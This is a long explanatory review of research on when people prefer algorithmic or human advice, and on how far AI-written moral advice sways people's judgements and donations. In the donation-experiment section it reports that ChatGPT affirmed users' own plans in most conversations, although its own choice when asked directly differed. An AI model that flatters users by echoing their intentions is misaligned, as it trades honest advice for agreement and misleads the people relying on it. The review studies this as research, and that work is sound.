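Logg and colleagues tested how people respond to advice before they see any mistakes. They showed 202 people a photograph of a man and asked them to estimate his weight. Everyone then received the same advice, 163 pounds. This was the average guess of 415 people in an earlier experiment, and it was one pound below the man's actual weight. Half the participants read that the number was the average of other people's estimates, and half read that an algorithm had calculated it from such estimates. Both descriptions were accurate, because averaging is a simple algorithm.

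People gave the advice a weight of 0.45 when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm and 0.30 when it was labelled as coming from people. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds would move to 152 with the algorithm's advice and to 149 with the human advice. Logg and colleagues called this algorithm appreciation. They also found it when participants predicted the chart positions of pop songs, with weights of 0.37 and 0.21, and even when participants predicted how attractive and funny a stranger would find a possible date. When the team asked 119 researchers to predict the dating result, the researchers on average expected people to give more weight to the human advice.

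These results are compatible with those of Dietvorst and colleagues, despite the apparent contradiction. In the 2015 studies, participants who had seen no forecasts either preferred the model or were about equally willing to choose it and the human. Logg and colleagues note that later writers often cite that paper as proof of a general aversion to algorithms, a claim Dietvorst and colleagues never made. Someone who asks a program for a forecast about the next decade is like Logg's participants, because nobody will know for years whether the forecast was right. A caseworker who uses the same program every day will see it make mistakes and may lose confidence in it, as Dietvorst's participants did after seeing the model err.

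People can also follow an algorithm more than a person and still follow it too little. In another experiment, 671 people received advice either from one randomly chosen person or from an algorithm that combined the estimates of 314 people. If errors are unrelated, the best weight for an average of n equally good guesses is n/(n + 1), so the algorithm deserved a weight of almost 1 and the single person 0.5. Participants actually gave the algorithm 0.34 and the person 0.24. They relied more on the algorithm, but fell much further short of the best weight for it than for the person.

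### Expert, peer or oneself

The human in most of these comparisons was another participant, with no special skill at guessing a man's weight. Logg and colleagues ran a version of the airline task in which they varied whose estimate was the alternative to the algorithm's, without showing anyone the algorithm's errors. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88 per cent of people based their bonus on the algorithm, compared with 66 per cent when it was their own. Their confidence in the algorithm was about the same in both cases, but they were more confident in their own estimates than in a stranger's. So some apparent distrust of machines is confidence in one's own judgement, which would also make people rely less on a human adviser.

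Real expertise can strengthen this effect. Logg and colleagues gave 70 American national security professionals and 301 members of the public the same four questions, including whether Britain would formally begin to leave the European Union by July 2017. The professionals gave little weight to advice, whether it was labelled as coming from people or from an algorithm. Their forecasts were about as accurate as the public's when the advice was attributed to people, but less accurate when it was attributed to an algorithm, because only the public listened to the algorithm. This result rests on only three forecasts, and the advice for one of them was badly wrong, so it is weak evidence that experts are generally less accurate when they trust themselves.

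People give a computer's advice less weight when the human adviser is an expert. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, 2020) cites two studies in which people gave more weight to experts' forecasts than to algorithms' forecasts. In one of them, people who imagined themselves as patients followed a recommendation about an operation more often when it came from a doctor than when it came from a computer. This may be sensible, since a patient who knows that the doctor trained for years but knows nothing about the computer has some reason to prefer the doctor. Logg and colleagues similarly argue that it is hard to tell whether such a preference is a mistake, because nobody can say how much weight a single expert deserves.

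One way to reduce this problem is to tell people what each adviser offers. In *Beyond Algorithm Aversion*, Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025) asked 211 British adults to imagine investing a tenth of their income with the help of a human expert or an algorithm. They described each as earning either 3 or 21 per cent, and as either giving advice or investing the money without asking. On a scale from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm), the average answer was 3.75, too close to the midpoint of 4 to count as a preference. Across three experiments, people cared about what they stood to gain and how much control they kept. If that holds outside imagined scenarios, people may resist a program that stops benefit payments more because it acts without asking the claimant than because it is a program.

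### What 163 studies add up to

The largest attempt to explain when people prefer machines is *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin* by Xin Qin, Jackson Lu and six colleagues. They pooled 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They predict that people will prefer AI only if they think it is more capable than humans at the task and see no need for personal treatment.

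MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* gives forecasting a product's sales as a task that meets both conditions. Diagnosing skin cancer does not meet the condition about personal treatment, even if the AI is as accurate as a doctor, because patients want somebody to consider their particular circumstances.

The results fit this. Where both conditions held, people preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations, and elsewhere they preferred humans by 0.50. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who rated the AI would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person who rated the human about 58 times in 100 for the tasks that suit AI. For the other tasks, the person who rated the human would give the higher rating about 64 times in 100.

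The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* gives a figure for each combination. The figures here exclude eight extreme results, and positive numbers indicate a preference for AI.

| | Little need for personal treatment | Personal treatment needed |
|---|---|---|
| AI thought more capable | 0.27 | −0.43 |
| AI thought less capable | −0.47 | −0.36 |

These are averages of very different studies. For tasks in the top left cell, the researchers expect 80 per cent of new studies to find an effect between −0.14 and 0.67, so a new study could still find a slight preference for humans. Neither the amount of logical reasoning nor the amount of emotion a task involves predicted when people would prefer AI, so people don't seem to simply hand over analytical work and keep emotional work for themselves.

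Most participants in the 163 studies never said how capable they considered the AI or how personal they considered the task. The analysis instead used ratings from a separate group of coders, who scored 93 kinds of decision on both. This is a weakness because people can see the same task differently. A recruiter may regard sorting CVs as routine, while the applicants regard it as highly personal because it affects their careers.

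Other factors had smaller effects in the pooled data. The preference for AI was stronger for physical robots than for algorithms without a body, when studies measured attitudes rather than behaviour, and when each participant judged only one source instead of comparing two. It was also stronger in countries with low unemployment, while the preference for humans was stronger in countries with more education and internet use. Lu suggests in MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) that people who fear losing their jobs to AI are less likely to welcome it. That is plausible, but countries with low unemployment differ from others in many ways, and a comparison of countries can't show what any individual feared.

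This framework only partly reconciles the 2015 and 2019 experiments, although MIT says it reconciles them. Seeing a model fail presumably makes it look less capable, which would lead people to prefer humans. But Dietvorst's participants did the same admissions task whether or not they had seen any errors, and some had become less willing to bet on the model even though they still thought it was more likely than they were to be perfect. Their reported judgement of its capability therefore doesn't explain the whole change.

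### Acting on advice and rating it

The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises another meta-analysis, which found that people who must decide whether to follow advice generally prefer a human adviser, while bystanders who only evaluate the advice show no significant preference. For example, people are more likely to adopt a health plan if a human recommends it, but they rate an AI's plan just as highly when they don't have to follow it. The preference for humans is also weaker when a decision feels distant, for instance because it has little personal relevance.

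This could be reconciled with Qin and Lu's account, in which people can prefer AI whether or not they act on its advice. The two analyses group similar evidence differently, and both patterns could arise from whether the task is personal. Imagine 20 studies in which people act on advice and 20 in which they only rate it. Suppose that in every study the preference for AI is −0.50 if the task is personal and 0.27 if it isn't, whether or not people act on the advice. Advice that people have to act on is often about their own health or money, so let 14 of the first 20 studies be personal, but only 7 of the other 20. The average preference is then −0.27 among people who act on the advice and almost exactly 0 among those who only rate it.

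These numbers are invented, and having to act on advice may well matter in itself, since someone who follows bad advice bears the consequences. The example shows only that both findings can be true. It also suggests that Logg's participants preferred the algorithm, even though they acted on the advice and could win money by it, because they were estimating a stranger's weight, which is hardly a personal matter.

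### What people say and what they do

Acting on advice differs from rating it in much the same way that reliance differs from stated trust. If attitudes favour AI more than behaviour does, as Qin, Lu and their colleagues found, a survey will overestimate how far people will follow it. A survey can also underestimate this. Schaap and colleagues cite research from 2023 in which people said they preferred human advice, but this preference didn't predict whose advice they used. A ministry planning to install a program would therefore learn more by recording how often its staff change their minds than by surveying them.

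People's reliance on algorithms is also fairly easy to change. Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, pooled 32 experiments on ways to reduce algorithm aversion and found an average effect of 0.23 standard deviations. Changing the setting in which people encountered the algorithm worked best, with an effect of 0.55, about as large as the usual preference for humans in Qin and Lu's analysis. The methods they list as most promising include telling people how many others found the algorithm useful and describing the task in more objective terms. Neither method improves the advice, and an employer could use either to make staff follow a bad program, so greater reliance is not always an improvement.

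Most of this evidence is older than today's chatbots. The newest articles in Qin and Lu's analysis date from 2022, and in many of these experiments the "algorithm" was just a label on a number. Recent results are mixed. In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025), people judged whether answers to economic questions were correct after being told that the answers came from economists or from chatbots. They showed no systematic preference for the economists. *Agent‐Related Perceptions of Automated Versus Human Agents* (Miederer, 2026), a meta-analysis of 1,191 results, found that customers still tend to react worse to automated service agents than to human ones.

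## Do people trust and follow machines on moral questions?

Most people say they would rather take moral advice from a human than from a machine. But when researchers give people advice, a machine's advice usually changes their judgments about as much as a human's. The researchers typically measure this by asking participants to mark a point on a line between two possible actions and checking whether the advice shifts the mark, rather than by calculating the weight of advice.

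### Trust in the adviser

Research on this distrust usually starts from Bigman and Gray's *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (2018). According to the summary in Myers and Everett's *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (2025), the aversion seemed to come from a belief that machines have no inner experience. But someone could object to a machine making a moral decision and still welcome its opinion, so Myers and Everett studied advisers.

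Four studies involved 2,604 people living in Britain. In the first, 1,008 people read moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, poisonous gas is flowing towards six hospital patients, and Helen can redirect it into a room with a single soldier. An adviser recommended either redirecting the gas, for the greater good, or leaving it, because killing is wrong even when it has good consequences. Some participants read that the adviser was a human expert and others that it was an AI system, but both gave the same recommendations for the same reasons.

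People trusted the AI less than a human adviser, were less willing to rely on it for other problems, and said they would blame someone more for following its advice. But whether they agreed with the advice predicted their trust much better than whether it came from a human. They seemed to regard good advice from the AI as a fluke. The more they agreed with a human adviser, the more they expected to agree with that adviser about a different problem, but this wasn't true of the AI.

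Part of the distrust may come from what people expect a machine to recommend. In the last study, 377 people read about a gunman who has planted a bomb in an office and will call off the explosion only if James kills a colleague at random. They saw what four unlabelled advisers recommended when the killing would save five people, when it would save about a thousand, and when Julie took James's place. One adviser always recommended the killing, one never did, one recommended it only to save the thousand, and one only when Julie was the killer.

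When asked which adviser was most likely to be an AI, 48.5 per cent of participants chose the one that always recommended killing, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Participants most trusted the adviser that never recommended killing, even above the one that changed its mind only when a thousand lives were at stake. Many people therefore seem to picture a machine as a strict utilitarian, and they dislike strictly utilitarian advice. However, in a smaller study without an adviser that always recommended killing, participants thought the erratic one was most likely to be the machine. The expectation that machines are utilitarian can't explain all of the distrust, because people trusted the AI less even when it refused to recommend killing.

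These participants all lived in one country. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) covers 6,896 people in 12 countries. They also generally trusted human advisers more than AI, particularly when the advice was utilitarian. They still moved their own judgements towards the AI's advice, especially when it appealed to duties.

People who agree with a machine may deny that it influenced them. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in the military, one participant wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Another thought the system probably based its suggestion on decent information but did not completely trust its moral reasoning. Participants who sided with the system gave their own reasons, such as that fewer people would die. Those may have been their real reasons, but we can't tell from their comments what they would have decided without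 the advice.

### Advice with the name removed

People might distrust machines because the advice is bad. Researchers can test this by hiding who wrote it.

In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni and colleagues compared explanations of why certain acts are wrong or acceptable, some written by GPT-4 and others by university undergraduates. Participants rated GPT-4's explanations as better, but could also tell which ones came from the machine, possibly because its answers were so polished. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the high ratings to style and notes that the comparison used only ten pairs of answers.

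*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with a stronger opponent than undergraduates, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' moral questions in The New York Times column The Ethicist. Nine hundred people rated advice on 50 dilemmas, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*. They rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more correct, thoughtful, trustworthy and moral than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced.

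GPT-4o's training text may have included some of those columns, with Appiah's answers. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) avoided this problem by using 20 dilemmas that the newspaper published after GPT-4's release in March 2023. They also gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as an example, so that the two sets of advice would be similar in style.

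A pilot study compared advice from Appiah and GPT-4 without telling participants which was which. It included 100 online participants, 69 business students, and an expert panel of academics and clergy. People who rated the advice one piece at a time found the two sources about equally useful. Those who saw both answers side by side chose GPT-4's 57 per cent of the time (59.6 per cent for the online participants, 51.3 for the students and 55.5 for the experts). Only the online participants clearly preferred the AI. Just 11 experts made these choices, so their result could easily have gone the other way.

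The main experiment had 642 participants in three groups, each of whom considered five of the dilemmas.

| What participants saw | What they had to choose | Choices favouring the human |
|---|---|---|
| The dilemma only | Whether to get advice from a human expert or an AI such as ChatGPT | 72.6% |
| Both answers, with sources named | The more useful answer | 53.2% |
| Both answers, with sources hidden | The more useful answer | 46.3% |

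Some of the fall from 72.6 to 53.2 per cent may come from a change of question rather than from seeing the advice. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that the first group answered a different question from the others. Someone can find an AI's answer more useful to a newspaper reader and still want a human to advise her about her own marriage. Only the last two rows isolate the effect of the label. Naming the sources shifted about seven choices in every hundred towards Appiah, so people did mark advice down slightly for coming from a machine.

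In four of the 20 dilemmas, however, people were less inclined to choose GPT-4 after seeing both its answer and Appiah's. These dilemmas, one of which was about moving unattended gear on a beach, were less emotional than the others. Appiah told the reader clearly what to do in these cases, while GPT-4's advice was more abstract.

Appiah exchanged emails with the researchers after the study. According to Knowledge at Wharton, he attributed the result to the AI's persuasiveness and to its having found a "cultural average". If he is right, high ratings don't show that the advice is good, because an answer close to what most people already think will please most raters. Advice to free one's slaves would have rated badly in a society of slave owners. What blind comparisons do show is that the distrust people express beforehand isn't a reaction to worse answers. (Christian Terwiesch, one of the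 researchers, has stopped reading the column, because knowing that he might as well ask ChatGPT has taken the fun out of it.)

### Do people change their minds?

People can admire advice without following it. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) reports three online experiments in Britain that tested whether AI-written advice changes people's moral judgements, and whether the reasons it gives contribute to any change.

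In the first experiment, 189 people judged six everyday dilemmas. In one, which was very like Ruth's, someone has agreed to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200, then discovers that it would sell for $300 online. Each dilemma came with four sentences of advice, which favoured the generous option for some participants and the selfish option for others. GPT-4o wrote all the advice. Some participants were told this, while others read that the author was "Frederick Shields, who holds a PhD in philosophy". They then gave their judgement on a slider from −50 (the selfish option) to 50 (the generous one).

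People who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than people who read generous advice. Whether the advice was attributed to ChatGPT or Shields made no detectable difference to this gap. However, people rated Shields as more reliable, at 58 out of 100 on average compared with 51 for ChatGPT. They also considered Shields more trustworthy, but only when the advice was generous.

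With 189 people, the experiment could have missed a fairly large difference in influence. The margin of error on the comparison between Shields and ChatGPT is about ten points either way, nearly as much as the effect of the advice. The result is more believable because Wolff also found no meaningful difference between the influence of AI and human advisers, in four studies for a dissertation at the University of Regensburg. In one study, people made a decision before receiving advice, and were much less likely to keep to it if the advice opposed it.

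### A bad adviser with one good answer

In their second experiment, Landes and colleagues tested whether an adviser's record matters. They told 490 people that they were helping to test a program called AdviceAI. Each participant judged either the laptop dilemma or one about a used car, then asked AdviceAI for advice about problems of their own choosing. It gave useful answers to half of the participants, but the researchers had instructed it to be useless to the rest. When one person in the second group asked how to handle teammates who weren't doing their share, it suggested daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plants.

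On a scale from −50 to 50, participants rated the useful version at 38 and the useless one at −33. Then everyone saw one of the sensible passages of advice from the first experiment, attributed to AdviceAI, and judged the original dilemma again. According to the statistical model, selfish advice moved the average answer by about 18 points whether AdviceAI's earlier answers had been useful or absurd. Generous advice moved it by about 6 points after useful answers and 11 after absurd ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

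People who had talked to the absurd version also said they were less willing to follow its advice, even though it had just influenced them as much as the useful version influenced the others. Its one sensible answer partly restored their opinion of it, raising their average rating of its quality from −33 to about zero.

These figures are a poor guide to how far moral advice moves people in general, because the researchers picked dilemmas in which ChatGPT's advice had already worked. Only three of the six dilemmas in the first experiment had shown a clear effect, and the researchers used two of those. This was reasonable because they wanted to find out *why* advice works, but the effect is probably smaller than 18 points elsewhere.

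### Good reasons, no reasons and squirrels

People who ignore an adviser's record might be doing something sensible, namely judging the reasons for themselves. In the third experiment, 663 people first received useful answers from AdviceAI and then selfish advice about the dilemma, in one of three versions:

- **Good reasons.** The four sentences from the first experiment, which pointed out, for instance, that the extra $100 could pay for education and that the uncle would probably understand.
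- **No reasons.** A recommendation to take the higher price, followed by a neutral description of the situation to make the text equally long.
- **Absurd reasons.** A recommendation to take the higher price because laptops can become sentient and might feel underappreciated, and because fortune-telling squirrels predict a good outcome.

The experiment found no detectable difference in effect between the version with good reasons and the version with none. If people were weighing the reasons, the good ones should have moved them further. Taken together, these two versions moved the average answer from 25 to 17, towards the selfish option. The absurd version moved people about 7 points the other way, towards keeping the promise.

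Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice "seems good enough" and accept it if nothing is obviously wrong. In an independent experiment with a dilemma about sacrificing one person to save others, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl also found that adding a justification made no difference (*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, 2025). If people usually take moral advice this way, many of them are deferring in the way that Hills and Howell criticised, even when the reasons are on the screen.

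The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it first appears. Advice without reasons moved people by 7 points, and the published averages imply that advice with good reasons moved them by about 10, so a larger experiment might show that reasons help a little. The reasons were also ones anybody could have thought of, such as that the extra $100 the laptop would fetch is useful. Reasons might matter more if they told people something new, for example that the uncle had already sold his old computer because he was relying on the promise.

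No group in the third experiment judged the dilemma twice without any advice. Some people may therefore have become more selfish because they thought about the money again. That can't explain everything, since generous advice in the second experiment made people less selfish, but it might explain part of the 7 points.

Participants' accounts of themselves don't fit the results well. Most denied that the advice had affected their answer, or that a recommendation from AdviceAI was in itself a reason to change it. Those who had seen good reasons were more likely to say they had rethought their answer than those who had seen none, but their answers hadn't clearly moved any further. Self-reports were more informative in Wolff's studies, where how helpful people found the advice predicted whether they revised their decisions.

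### A conversation before a donation

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (November 2026) put real money at stake. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would keep if they won and how much would go to a charity, the Against Malaria Foundation. Before deciding, some discussed the choice in a live text chat with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and the rest had no adviser. The researchers told everybody truthfully whom or what they would be talking to. The study had 572 participants, including the human advisers.

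This time people trusted the machine more. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated ChatGPT's trustworthiness at 5.6 on average and the human advisers' at 4.4, a difference of 0.92 standard deviations. They also found ChatGPT more rational and more convincing. But what they gave away did not reflect these ratings.

| Adviser | Average donation |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | £25.80 |
| Another participant | £28.30 |
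| Nobody | £30.40 |

None of the differences is statistically significant. This is fairly good evidence that ChatGPT and the human advisers had similar effects, but weaker evidence that talking to ChatGPT had no effect. Compared with no advice, the results are compatible with anything from a fall of about £10, a third of the average donation, to a rise of about £1.

The conversations help to explain why ChatGPT did no better or worse than the human advisers. When advisers named an amount to give, ChatGPT suggested £36.70 on average and the humans £35.90. When the researchers put the decision directly to ChatGPT, it gave the entire £97 to charity all 20 times. But in conversation it adjusted to the other person, and it affirmed what people planned to do in 87 per cent of chats, compared with 47 per cent for the human advisers.

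An adviser that agrees with everyone can have a great deal of authority without changing the average donation. Suppose a woman plans to give £20, ChatGPT tells her that £20 is a thoughtful amount, and she gives £20. This doesn't show that she would have ignored a suggestion of £40. The weight of advice can't be calculated for her, because the advice equals her first estimate and the formula would divide by zero. The agreement might still have made people more confident, but the experiment found no significant difference in their confidence.

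### Why trust and influence come apart

People trusted the AI less than a human in Myers and Everett's experiments and much more in Maier and colleagues', but the humans were very different. Myers and Everett described theirs as experts with extensive training. Those in the donation experiment were strangers recruited online, who wrote an average of 65 words per conversation while ChatGPT wrote 525. The choice of human also mattered in Logg and colleagues' experiments on factual questions. It therefore means very little to say that people do or don't trust machines on moral questions without specifying which human the machine is compared with.

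People in the donation experiment also rated ChatGPT after talking to it about their own decision, whereas Myers and Everett's participants knew little about their AI except that it was one. The newspaper dilemmas suggest that a preference for humans is strongest in people who haven't yet seen any advice. Nobody has varied all these things in one experiment, so it isn't clear how much the weak human advisers, the conversation and a better model each contributed to the reversal.

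The gap between stated trust and influence may be rational. When people rate how trustworthy an adviser is, they judge all the answers it might give, but a participant deciding about the laptop needs to assess only one. You can think a colleague is usually wrong and still see that he is right today. Myers and Everett's participants seem to have reasoned this way when they agreed with an AI but expected to disagree with it next time. The same reasoning would explain why AdviceAI's advice about potted plants didn't stop people from accepting a sensible paragraph about an uncle.

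This defence works only if people assess the answer itself. If they accept it because nothing looks wrong, as Landes and colleagues think, their low opinion of the adviser protects them very little. They would reject nonsense about squirrels, but they wouldn't notice that a fluent paragraph had left out the most important consideration. Chatbots seldom write such nonsense unless somebody tells them to, so people who check only for nonsense will rarely reject an answer.

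Moral advice can change what people do, even though ChatGPT did not change donations. Maier and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Leib and colleagues in which advice that encouraged dishonesty made people more dishonest when money was at stake, whether a human or an AI had written it. They also cite economic games in which human advice led to more generous behaviour than AI advice did. ChatGPT in the donation experiment had no instructions to argue for anything, unlike the programs that wrote one-sided advice about the laptop. The donation result is therefore much weaker evidence about a chatbot that a company or charity has set up to persuade than about one that goes along with its user.

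### From experiments to ordinary use

Except in the donation experiment, most of these participants judged a written story about someone they would never meet, which probably makes them easier to sway. A person who sells the laptop in real life has to face her uncle at Christmas, and she knows how he behaved when she last let him down. But she also has more reason to look for advice that excuses her.

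Many participants were also strangers taking a survey for pay, and not all of them read carefully. In Krügel and colleagues' *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, only 767 of 1,851 Americans answered correctly when asked who had advised them and what the advice had been. If people don't notice whether their adviser is a human or an AI, the label can't affect their answers, and the two will look equally influential. Krügel and colleagues therefore analysed only the 767. In Landes and colleagues' first experiment, people must have noticed the label to some extent, since they rated Shields as more reliable. In the donation experiment, 36 per cent of the people who had a human adviser thought they had been talking to an AI, but the results were the same when the researchers left those people out.

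These studies used older models than the ones people use now. GPT-4 wrote the advice that was compared with Appiah's, and GPT-4o wrote the advice about the laptop. Better models would presumably do at least as well in blind comparisons. Their effect on behaviour is harder to predict, since it may depend less on how well a chatbot writes than on whether its makers have trained it to disagree with people.

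Researchers also assigned people an adviser, whereas people outside experiments choose whether to ask a chatbot. Landes and colleagues think that people who dislike moral advice from AI are unlikely to ask for it, so its overall effect may be slight. But this also means that those who do ask are probably more trusting than the average participant. Maier and colleagues cite 2025 Ipsos research in which nearly one in five Britons said they turned to AI for personal advice. Experiments on people picked at random will tend to underestimate how far these users follow the advice they get, particularly if they return to the same chatbot every week.

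## Why do people trust machines, even unreliable ones?

Trust in an adviser helps people only if it is calibrated, meaning that it rises and falls with how good the adviser is. In a study by Landes and colleagues, participants accepted a sensible paragraph from a program that had just recommended interpretive dance, so their reliance can't have depended much on the program's record. Psychologists have proposed several causes for this sort of trust. These can operate together, and an experiment in which people follow a machine often doesn't reveal which ones are at work.

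### The belief that machines are objective

Blay Whitby traced the apparent lack of prejudice in computers to a "logical myth", and pointed out that in practice they reflect the prejudices of their designers. S. Shyam Sundar, a media researcher at Penn State, calls a similar belief the machine heuristic, a rule of thumb that machines are more secure and trustworthy than people. Someone who applies it can trust a program just because it is a machine, without assessing that particular program.

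Sundar and Jinyoung Kim tested the idea in *Machine Heuristic* (2019). They had 160 people book a flight through a human or machine chat agent, which then asked for a credit card number. People were more willing to give the number to the machine. According to Penn State's *People more likely to trust machines than humans with their private information*, this difference was much larger among people who held the belief strongly and absent among people who didn't hold it. A general liking for automated booking would have shown up in both groups, so the belief probably matters.

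But Sundar and Kim measured the belief rather than assigning it, so people who held it may have differed in other ways, such as having had better experiences with online shops. Participants also reported only what they intended to do. Trusting a machine not to steal or pass on personal information is also different from trusting its answers to be right.

In *Zombies in the Loop?*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2022) tested moral advice that people had good reason to distrust. Across three experiments, 1,593 Americans chose between a friend and a stranger. In one story, a recruiter finds the stranger better qualified but feels obliged to her friend. In another, a prosecutor picks which of two suspicious firms to raid, and in the third, a health official fills a place on the waiting list for a kidney. An adviser said, without giving reasons, either that favouring the friend was acceptable or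 that it was not. Participants then answered on a scale from 0 (the friend) to 100 (the stranger). The table shows the difference in average answers between the two recommendations.

| Source of the advice | Effect (points) |
|---|---|
| An impartial human adviser | 16.0 |
| An algorithm modelled on impartial advisers | 12.8 |
| An algorithm that works in an unknown way | 11.0 |
| An algorithm modelled on convicted criminals | 17.5 |
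| A convicted criminal | 1.6 |

People ignored the convict but followed a program that imitated convicts, about as much as they followed an impartial human. We would expect this if people think a judgement becomes objective once a computer delivers it.

The difference has other possible explanations. The story presented the algorithm as a tool for telling whether favouring a friend is acceptable, so participants may have assumed that somebody had checked it before giving it to a recruiter. They had no such reason to trust a lone convict. A program based on many convicts may also seem more sensible than any one of them. The last two rows are also not a properly randomised comparison, because Krügel and colleagues collected the answers about the algorithm before those about the human convict. About 63 per cent of the second group were men, compared with 40 per cent of the first. The difference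 survived an adjustment for age and sex, but the groups may have differed in ways that nobody measured.

About three quarters of the participants said they would have made the same judgement without any advice, but more than half thought that most other participants would not have. People who believe they would have reached the same judgement anyway have no reason to guard against an adviser's influence.

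### Expecting few errors, and not looking for them

In the early 2000s, Mary Dzindolet and colleagues had students look for camouflaged soldiers in photographs with an automated aid. The students expected the aid to be reliable before they had seen it work. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers explained why an aid might go wrong. The explanation also made people rely more on unreliable aids.

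Dzindolet explains this by proposing that people expect automation to be nearly perfect, so a single error contradicts their expectation, whereas they expect colleagues to make errors. This would also explain why Dietvorst's participants expected far too much of the airline model before they had seen it work. Their initial optimism may be fairly sensible, because most of the automation people meet, such as calculators and lifts, works almost every time, but it is a mistake to expect the same of a program that predicts airline traffic or advises on a promise. Even so, people will probably soon stop trusting a bad adviser if they can see its errors.

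People may trust unreliable machines because they don't check them. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking, and so to repeat its errors and omissions. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the standard experiment on it in 1999. Students did a simulated flight task in which they had to respond to events shown on gauges, and some also had a computer aid that announced the events. The gauges were always right and the aid was nearly always right, so the students with the aid had more information, but they did worse. They missed events that the aid failed to announce, and they followed its instructions even when the gauges contradicted them.

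In a benefits office, a caseworker would make the first kind of mistake by overlooking a family in trouble because no risk score flagged it, and the second by stopping a payment because the program recommended it, even though a letter in the file shows the program is wrong.

A rival explanation is that people sensibly save effort by not checking. Suppose an aid is wrong in 2 cases out of 100, checking a case takes a clerk 3 minutes, and correcting an error later takes an hour. Checking all 100 cases takes 300 minutes and saves 120, so the clerk seems right not to check. In a later experiment, Skitka and colleagues made people accountable for their accuracy or overall performance, and the errors became less common. This suggests that people had been able to check but hadn't thought it worth the trouble. But the calculation includes only the office's time. When the clerk saves time by not checking,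 a family may go without money for six weeks because of an error, and they lose far more than an hour.

### Taking fluency for understanding

The ELIZA effect is the tendency to credit a program with understanding because its replies make sense. Until recently, anything that produced coherent and relevant sentences did understand them, so people had good reason to treat such sentences as evidence of a mind. People also read meaning into the replies. When ELIZA linked bullies to a boyfriend, the woman at the typewriter had to supply the reason why the two might be connected.

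"Understanding" covers both reasoning well and having feelings, but only the belief that a machine reasons well seems to encourage people to rely on it. Clara Colombatto, Jonathan Birch and Stephen Fleming asked people in 2025 which mental abilities they thought a language model had, then let them revise their answers to a task after seeing its advice. Those who thought it more intelligent took more of the advice, while those who credited it with more experience, such as emotions, took if anything less. So people who rely on a chatbot may simply think it is clever, without being under the delusion that alarmed Weizenbaum.

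It is often reasonable to treat fluency as some evidence of a language model's quality, because the models that write best also tend to know most. Fluency is much weaker evidence that a particular answer is right, because a model can write a wrong paragraph as smoothly as a right one. *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas, 2025) describes research in which fluent answers weakened what psychologists call epistemic vigilance, the habit of checking whether a source is credible and coherent.

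### Distrust of the human alternatives

Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas propose that some trust in machines is really distrust of people. They gave 55 students at a Colombian university 30 situations, such as wanting to know what year the light bulb was invented, or wanting revenge. For each, the students chose whether to seek guidance from a chatbot, a voice assistant, a friend of their own age, an adult or a priest. They chose adults 35 per cent of the time and chatbots 28 per cent. They preferred chatbots on factual matters and people on social and moral ones.

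In three situations where chatbots were popular, students who trusted priests, friends and adults less were more likely to choose the chatbot. But the pattern was weak. The statistical models scored between 0.54 and 0.63 on a measure where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect prediction.

The design could also produce this pattern by itself. If a student ranks an adult first and a chatbot second, and then loses faith in adults, she will choose the chatbot without trusting it any more than before. That switch may be perfectly rational. Privacy could also produce the pattern. Somebody who wants revenge may ask a chatbot rather than a priest because the priest would remember the conversation, whatever she thinks of his judgement.

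### An escape from the dilemma

The question itself might also be the cause. In the experiment where reasons made no difference, reported in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked 1,269 Americans whether it would be right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people. Each participant first read advice from either ChatGPT or an unnamed "moral advisor" for or against sacrificing one person to save five. Some of the advice included an argument. The table shows how many participants then said that pushing the stranger was right.

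| Adviser | Argument given? | After advice in favour | After advice against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral adviser | Yes | 75% | 18% |
| Moral adviser | No | 78% | 19% |
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% |

Participants found the advice more plausible when it came with an argument, but the argument didn't increase the advice's influence on them. The researchers explain this by saying that dilemmas are distressing and advice offers an easy way out, so people take whatever advice they get and then persuade themselves that they had good reason to.

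They support this with ratings from the people who followed the advice. These people gave ChatGPT less moral authority than the human adviser, but rated the same advice as more plausible when it came from ChatGPT (4.31 out of 6, compared with 3.79, when the advice included an argument). The researchers think people inflated the advice's plausibility to make up for the missing authority.

Rationalisation is possible, but the ratings could also differ because they include only people who followed the advice. Suppose some people follow a moral adviser out of respect, whatever the text says, but follow ChatGPT only if the text convinces them. Those who follow ChatGPT will then rate the text more highly on average, even if they haven't rationalised anything. Across all participants, including those who rejected the advice, the gap in plausibility ratings was less than 0.2.

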